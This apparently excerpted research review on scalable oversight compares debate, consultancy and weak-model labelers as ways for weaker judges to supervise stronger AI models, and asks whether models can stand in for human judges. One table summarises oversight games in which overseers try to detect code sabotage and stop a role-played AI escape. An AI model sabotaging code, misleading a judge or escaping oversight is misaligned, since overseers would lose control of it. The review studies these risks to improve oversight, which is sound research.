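The only positive result with nothing hidden was for GPT-3.5, with a p-value of 0.037. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 14% of the time.

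The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Half were about formal logic, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. More quotations would not have helped, because the judge already had the refutation.

The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and six of them depended on an ambiguous question. Those failures reflect flaws in the dataset more than poor judgment by the judge.

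Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either lowered their accuracy or made no difference, although reasoning helped the small Qwen3 judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges may have relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the debate.

They also suspect that the models had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so a judge with some training in the role might benefit more. Developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers.

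### Judges that agree with right and wrong answers alike

In open consultancy, the strong model picks its own answer. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, it picked the right one 84% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

Such a judge can still be fairly accurate. If it accepts 90% of the consultant's answers, regardless of whether they are correct, it will be right on 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 10, or about 77%, of the questions. That is less than the 84% it would score by accepting everything, and its verdicts don't indicate which answers are wrong. A developer who used them as a training signal would reward the strong model's wrong answers at the same rate as its correct ones.

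Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and an opponent must defend the other. Judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the chosen answer was right, but much better when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy does not show this advantage. On tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy had the higher accuracy because the strong model was right 88% of the time and judges became more accurate by agreeing with it. Tests of this kind therefore need to report accuracy separately for the strong model's right and wrong answers.

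### Code and puzzles with everything visible

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the correct output grid.

One copy of the strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree, so neither copy has to defend an assigned answer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution without a critic.

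The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of solutions that rightly received the verdict, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 60% accurate. Its F1 is 75 out of 100 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 37.5.

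The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, followed by the judge's macro-F1. The macro-F1 scores come from a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Strong model / judge | Strong model alone (%) | Judge alone (%) | Judge sees only the solution | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
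| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

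The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so one independent criticism would have been enough and would have used less compute.

### What the successful pairs had in common

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

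In the three successful pairs, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than that of a judge that saw only the solution, but in the other two the scores were about level. Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the unsuccessful pairs, so that ability alone was not enough for a pair to succeed.

To see whether judges checked claims, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts. The three judges that benefited from debate worked through the solution themselves in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges often just summarized what the critic said.

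Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers call the critic's advantage over the judge a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general capability may explain part of the pattern.

The later post complicates the claim about checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge correctly identified 87.5% of cases where the critic was right (its recall), but 46.6% of cases where the critic was wrong. Critics are probably wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges probably often just approved the critic's view, although they were instructed to verify the solution themselves.

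In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so an experimenter could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict with nearly the same result. That works while the critic is honest, but a judge that usually follows the critic would give little protection against one that was trying to mislead it. This experiment had no such critics. One reader of the post objected that the procedure was "a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary grader with extra steps, rather than adversarial debate.

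The same reader suspected that macro-F1 favored debate, because that metric rewards judges that give both verdicts about equally often. In reply, the researchers published plain accuracies. Accuracy was still higher with debate in the three successful pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

The post also added three pairs on math problems and counted two of them as successes. In one of these, gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, 68.2 after consultancy and 74.6 after debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score.

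The judge and critic in every pair came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots, so a judge from another developer might respond differently to the same debates.

### Judges too weak to follow the argument

A judge has to be weak enough to need help but still able to use it. Gemma 7B was probably too weak in Kenton's experiment, since debate didn't help it even when the debaters quoted from a text it had never seen.

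Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, created a much larger ability gap. They consider missing information a poor proxy for missing ability, so they hid nothing. They took difficult questions from GPQA and two similar datasets and kept only those that exactly one of two strong models answered correctly. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 11% to 26% of these questions correctly.

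After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average. Tossing a coin between the two strong models' answers would have scored 50%, so the apparent big improvement came from narrowing the choice to two answers. The debates didn't help these judges choose between them.

In another, cooperative procedure, the strong models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their minds. Judge accuracy rose to 62.1%. The strong models almost always reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the improvement came from the strong models and the judge contributed almost nothing. Always trusting the better of the two models would have scored 64.6%, but the judge could not have known which one was better.

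Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure relies on the strong models being honest. It may be a good way to get better answers, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a weak judge could catch a dishonest model.

Weak judges can also do worse after a debate than before it. In experiments that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Showing the judge the solutions without arguments worked at least as well in nearly every condition.

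The worst results came from programming problems on which two debaters each wrote a solution and both solutions were wrong. The judge was 62% accurate after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that two models answering each other's objections made it seem that at least one must be right, and they named the judge's ability as the bottleneck.

Problems in the dataset may explain some of the judges' errors. In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the high rate of wrongly approved programs to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. An automated review found at least one quality problem in 646 of the 1,140 original programming tasks. Some judges may have approved a program that met the instructions but failed a faulty test. Experimenters should read some of the cases a judge got wrong before concluding that it is too weak.

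### Judges too strong to need one

At the other extreme, a judge that can evaluate the solution without help gains little from a critic. Elasky and colleagues showed the larger Qwen pair's programming debates to a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. They also gave both judges simpler instructions. The table shows by how many macro-F1 points debate outperformed consultancy.

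| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Scores after debate stayed between 83 and 85 in all four cases. The gain from debate shrank because the judges' scores without a critic rose, so the apparent value of debate depended heavily on how weak the judge was.

The judge's instructions had a more surprising effect. Originally, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defense and verify the solution by working through an example. In some debates, both models correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them with a counterexample it had made up, often using faulty arithmetic. Simpler instructions raised the smaller judge's score after consultancy from 69.2 to 77.4, so part of its weakness had come from the wording of the prompt.

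The same change had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B. It scored lower with the simpler instructions in every procedure, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. A prompt that works well for one judge may therefore be unfair to another.

The most informative design would use several judges of increasing ability and report the results for all of them. If researchers instead choose the judge for which debate looks best, they will overestimate debate's value. They could avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the judge and another to test debate with that judge.

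### Measuring the gap with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap on a scale borrowed from chess. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a chance of 1/11, or about 9%.

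Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena. The researchers also had the models play four oversight games against one another and calculated two ratings for each model in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then plotted these game ratings against the general rating.

They expected the line to have two flat parts. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and a small improvement makes no difference. Above a higher level, it plays perfectly, as a competent adult plays tic-tac-toe. General ability affects the outcome only between these levels. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. Gemma 7B may have been on the lower flat part when judging debates.

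The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's. In these estimates, the overseer uses a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, whenever that improves its chances.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7 |
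| Mafia | Identify the one hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5 |
| Backdoor code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4 |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, although debate appears far safer than the other games. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picked a side at random would win half the time. In the other games, a player choosing at random would almost never win.

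The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an opponent more than 274 points stronger. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without flattening out.

A higher rating in one of these roles does not always mean that a model is better at deceiving the overseer. Stronger models won more often at sabotaging code, but mainly because more of their sabotage worked. The overseer was no less likely to detect the sabotage that did work.

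### What a single number leaves out

The pairs in the programming experiment show why one measure of weakness is not enough. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points lower than that of the model it judged, and gpt-oss-20B's was 8.7 points lower, but debate substantially helped the Qwen judge and not the gpt-oss judge. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap of 13.2 points and did not benefit either.

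Solving problems and judging solutions are also different abilities. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, less than half as many as Opus 4.5, but had a higher macro-F1 when judging solutions without help. The two models judged solutions from different proposers, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, someone using puzzle scores to pick the weaker judge would have chosen Gemini 3 Flash, which may well have been the better judge.

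A more useful description of a judge would include how well it solves problems, how well it judges a solution without a critique, and how its verdict changes when a critic is right or wrong. Experimenters could measure the last of these by having some critics attack correct solutions and defend incorrect ones. A judge that checks claims should resist these critics better than one that defers to them. This test might distinguish two judges with the same overall score.

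A person with that score might differ from both of them. A biologist judging a program might not know enough to evaluate it but still notice that the critic had contradicted itself, while a small model might know the programming language but miss the contradiction. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and they say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge arguments made by superhuman AI.

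## People and weak models judging the same material

Kenton and colleagues describe their model judges as "stand-ins for human judges". The most direct way to test whether models can stand in for people is to give both the same material and compare their verdicts, but few experiments have done this.

### The same debates for people and models

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false one is that it became the first public petascale computer. They took the true statements from specialist sources, but no expert in these fields checked the pairs.

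Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the two statements. The judges had all the text that the debaters had.

The study had 507 human participants, all non-experts, in five experiments. In the two most relevant experiments, each person chose a statement, saw one debate or consultancy, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who went through consultancy.

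Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 moved to the correct one. If they had switched regardless of which statement was true, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the correct answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.25.

The table compares the people who read a debate with five commercial models that judged the same set of debates. The last two columns convert the paper's percentages into counts.

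| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
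| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. But together the five models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers, or 37%, about the same share as people did. The models gained less overall mainly because they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. If people had started at Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 85.3% and switched answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen by almost 4 points.

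People who knew more would probably abandon fewer right answers, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The models' counts are also small, and each model judged nearly every question twice, once with the arguments in each order. Still, the counts are not evidence that these five models are generally worse than people at recognizing a correction.

Debate lowered the accuracy of three small open models, from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, although only Gemma's decline was statistically significant. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect.

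### Unequal gaps in ability

Carro and colleagues say that the gap between judge and debater was largest for people and the small open models and smallest for the commercial models. They ranked the models by general benchmarks but inferred the human gap from the participants' lack of expertise, so the human and model gaps are not on the same scale. People also started well below even the small models on these questions.

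The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models had probably seen many of the facts in training. The researchers also suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the gap between the debaters and the judge is neither too small, as it may have been for Claude Sonnet 4, nor too large for the judge to evaluate the arguments, as with the small open models.

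People knew the least at the start and still benefited, so a single scale of ability cannot explain the results for both people and small models. People may have lacked the facts but been able to follow the arguments. The small models knew more of the facts, but the order of presentation easily misled them.

To bring the starting scores closer together, the researchers also instructed the models to hold a correct or an incorrect belief about each general topic. The commercial models then started at 50% to 54%. They corrected between 7% and 31% of their wrong answers, a smaller share than people did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still improved significantly overall.

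The people and models in this comparison had matched scores, but the models' errors were unnatural. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have kept a wrong answer because it was following the first instruction. In related experiments with groups of judges, models with a false assigned belief were also less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People's confidence after a debate was more useful, since their answers were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

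People and the model differed more clearly in consultancy, where the judge hears a single adviser. Of the 41 people who started with the right answer, 18 abandoned it. Claude Sonnet 4, without an assigned belief, did so in 22 of 162 cases. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while the model's fell from 85 to 81. An experimenter who tested consultancy only on this model would underestimate how easily one persuasive adviser can mislead people who know little about the subject.

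### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

People's and models' scores were much closer in an earlier study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. GPT-4o argued about 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

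GPT-4o then judged the same claims under the same procedures and was right 69.8% of the time after debate. This was almost the same accuracy as the human judges, but GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases.

Judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302). The error consistency is therefore about (0.679 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.24, which means their mistakes overlapped only a little more than they would by chance. To know whether 0.24 is low, one would need the figure for two people judging the same debate, since people disagree with each other too.

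After consultancy, GPT-4o and the human judges agreed 52.2% of the time, no better than chance. Rahman and colleagues tried to make the model judge more like the participants by giving it the participants' demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised agreement to 64.7% after consultancy but did not raise it after debate. The added information also made the model more accurate than people, at about 78% after debate, so it was no longer as weak as the supervisors it represented.

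In this study, debate beat consultancy for people and for every kind of model judge, so an experimenter who only wanted to know which procedure was better could have used any of these judges. Among Carro's judges, the choice mattered more, because debate was not significantly better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was judging.

### A small model's labels in place of human ones

Models can also replace people as labelers. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses for which crowd workers had chosen the better one. They trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on half of these choices and then had it label the other half.

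Next, they trained two copies of a larger model on that second half, one with the small model's labels and one with the original human labels. They first trained each copy to imitate the preferred responses, then to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The main score was a reward model's rating of the students' responses to new prompts. Students trained on the small model's labels scored slightly higher at every size tested, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and in three other model families. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts and chose each kind of student's responses about equally often. No people rated the responses.

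The table shows the reward model's average scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter student.

| Labels used for training | Labels matching the human choice (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 |
| Human labels | 100 | 4.63 |
| All of the small model's labels | 60.6 | 4.84 |
| Only those that matched the human choice | 100 | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradicted it | 0 | 4.01 |
| Human labels, with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6 | 3.91 |
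| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0 | 1.53 |

The small model agreed with the human choice only 60.6% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It did not reproduce individual human judgments well, which counts against interpreting it as a good substitute for people. However, its disagreements did far less damage than random errors.

The likely reason is that most disagreements were close calls. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which response was better, it gave its more common answer 84% of the time on pairs where the small model and the human agreed, but 66% of the time where they disagreed. A student learns little from such close pairs, however they are labeled. Even labels that contradicted every human choice raised the score, probably in part because the student first learned to imitate the chosen responses. Both responses in these pairs typically scored above 5, far above what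 the untrained student wrote.

Alternatively, the human labels may be noisy. When the small model and the human disagreed, the reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time. Many human choices therefore look doubtful, though the reward model agreed with the human more often. The small model was trained on tens of thousands of human choices and, because of its limited capacity, may have learned the general pattern and ignored individual quirks. If so, the experiment compared human labels with a smoothed version of human labels, and the small model was not an independent substitute for people.

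The scoring might also be too coarse to tell good supervisors apart. It can detect serious damage, since random errors lowered the score by 0.7 points. But labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 produced scores of 4.84, 4.78, 4.91 and 4.52, a narrow range for such different models. Across five other splits of the data, the small model's labels scored 4.81 on average and the human labels 4.67. The reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

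The second and third interpretations together fit the evidence best. Noisy labels and many close calls make it hard for one labeler to outperform another, and the scores vary too much to reveal a small difference. The study supports using a small model to extend an existing set of human labels, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model would err on the same items as people when the work is beyond what people can evaluate.

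Tao and Li measured the quality of students' responses, while the OpenAI study measured how well students predicted human choices. This difference may explain why Tao and Li's result seems to conflict with the OpenAI study's finding that students trained on a small model's preference labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. A model can write good responses without being able to predict which of two similar ones a crowd worker preferred.

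### Comparing mistakes item by item

Human and model errors partly overlapped in the fact-checking and deception tasks discussed earlier. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) looked more closely at the mistakes. They collected 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students, and gave them to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

When the smallest model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing among the three wrong options at random. For larger models, the figure rose to as much as 59%. This is encouraging for using small models as stand-ins for people, because even a very small model tends to choose the same wrong answers as students.

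Students do not always choose the most common wrong answer. If 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, then B accounts for only 46% of their mistakes. Liu and colleagues found only a modest correlation, 0.28 to 0.37, between the probability a model assigned to each wrong option and how many students chose it. Even if a model chose the students' most common wrong answer on every question it missed, it could still miss mostly questions that students find easy.

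Other studies test whether a model can replace a human annotator. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) start with several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement within the group falls. By default, they allow disagreement to increase by at most 10%. If chance-corrected agreement among people were 0.60, agreement in the group with the model would have to stay above 0.56. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

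Passing this test is not enough to make a model a suitable weak supervisor for an oversight experiment. The test has no ground truth, so it counts errors that the model shares with people as agreement. It also accepts a model that is more consistent than a typical annotator, and in many of the successful cases the model increased agreement. That is useful for labeling data cheaply, but a weak supervisor should be no better than the people it represents.

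Agreement with people on fixed items also does not show how a judge responds to argument. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators on 1,994 items and classed gpt-oss-20b as human-like. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was 0.765, compared with 0.801 between annotators. Yet Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b was one of the judges that often summarized what a critic said instead of checking the solution.

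Even when people and models notice the same error, they may weigh it differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored color errors about 20 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o scored the two almost the same. Adding more models may not solve the problem, because a panel of models may provide fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that even odd-looking mistakes on individual questions were remarkably consistent across language models.

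### What a validation study would need

A good validation study would give people and models the same questions and record their answers before anyone argues. Several people should answer each question, because agreement between people is the standard a model has to meet, as it was for the two-test rule for judging programs.

The experimenters would then choose models whose unaided accuracy matched the human group's. They should vary the model's size or training to get this match, since telling a capable model to believe something false creates errors that may not resemble human ones. They could then compare which questions the people and the models got wrong and which wrong answers they chose.

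After that, every judge would read the same fixed arguments, in varying order. Some arguments would support the judge's first answer and others would oppose it, and either kind could be right or wrong. Because the hidden-story debates suggested that the same arguments may not persuade people and models equally, the experimenters would report the share of wrong first answers that judges corrected separately from the share of right ones they abandoned.

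The study would have to be larger than that of Carro and colleagues, in which 54 people started with a wrong answer. It would need about 140 initially wrong answers from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 35% and 20%. If half of the judges started out wrong, that would mean about 280 people, each judging one debate.

The test proposed earlier for labelers would train one student on human labels and another on model labels. People would also need to compare the students' responses without knowing which student gave which response. Where a question has an answer key, the responses would be scored against it instead.

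A model that fails some of these comparisons might still be useful for screening oversight methods. If it consistently ranked several methods in the same order as people did, experimenters could use it to discard the weakest methods and reserve human judges for the rest. They would need to recheck that the rankings agree whenever they changed the type of task or used much stronger debaters.
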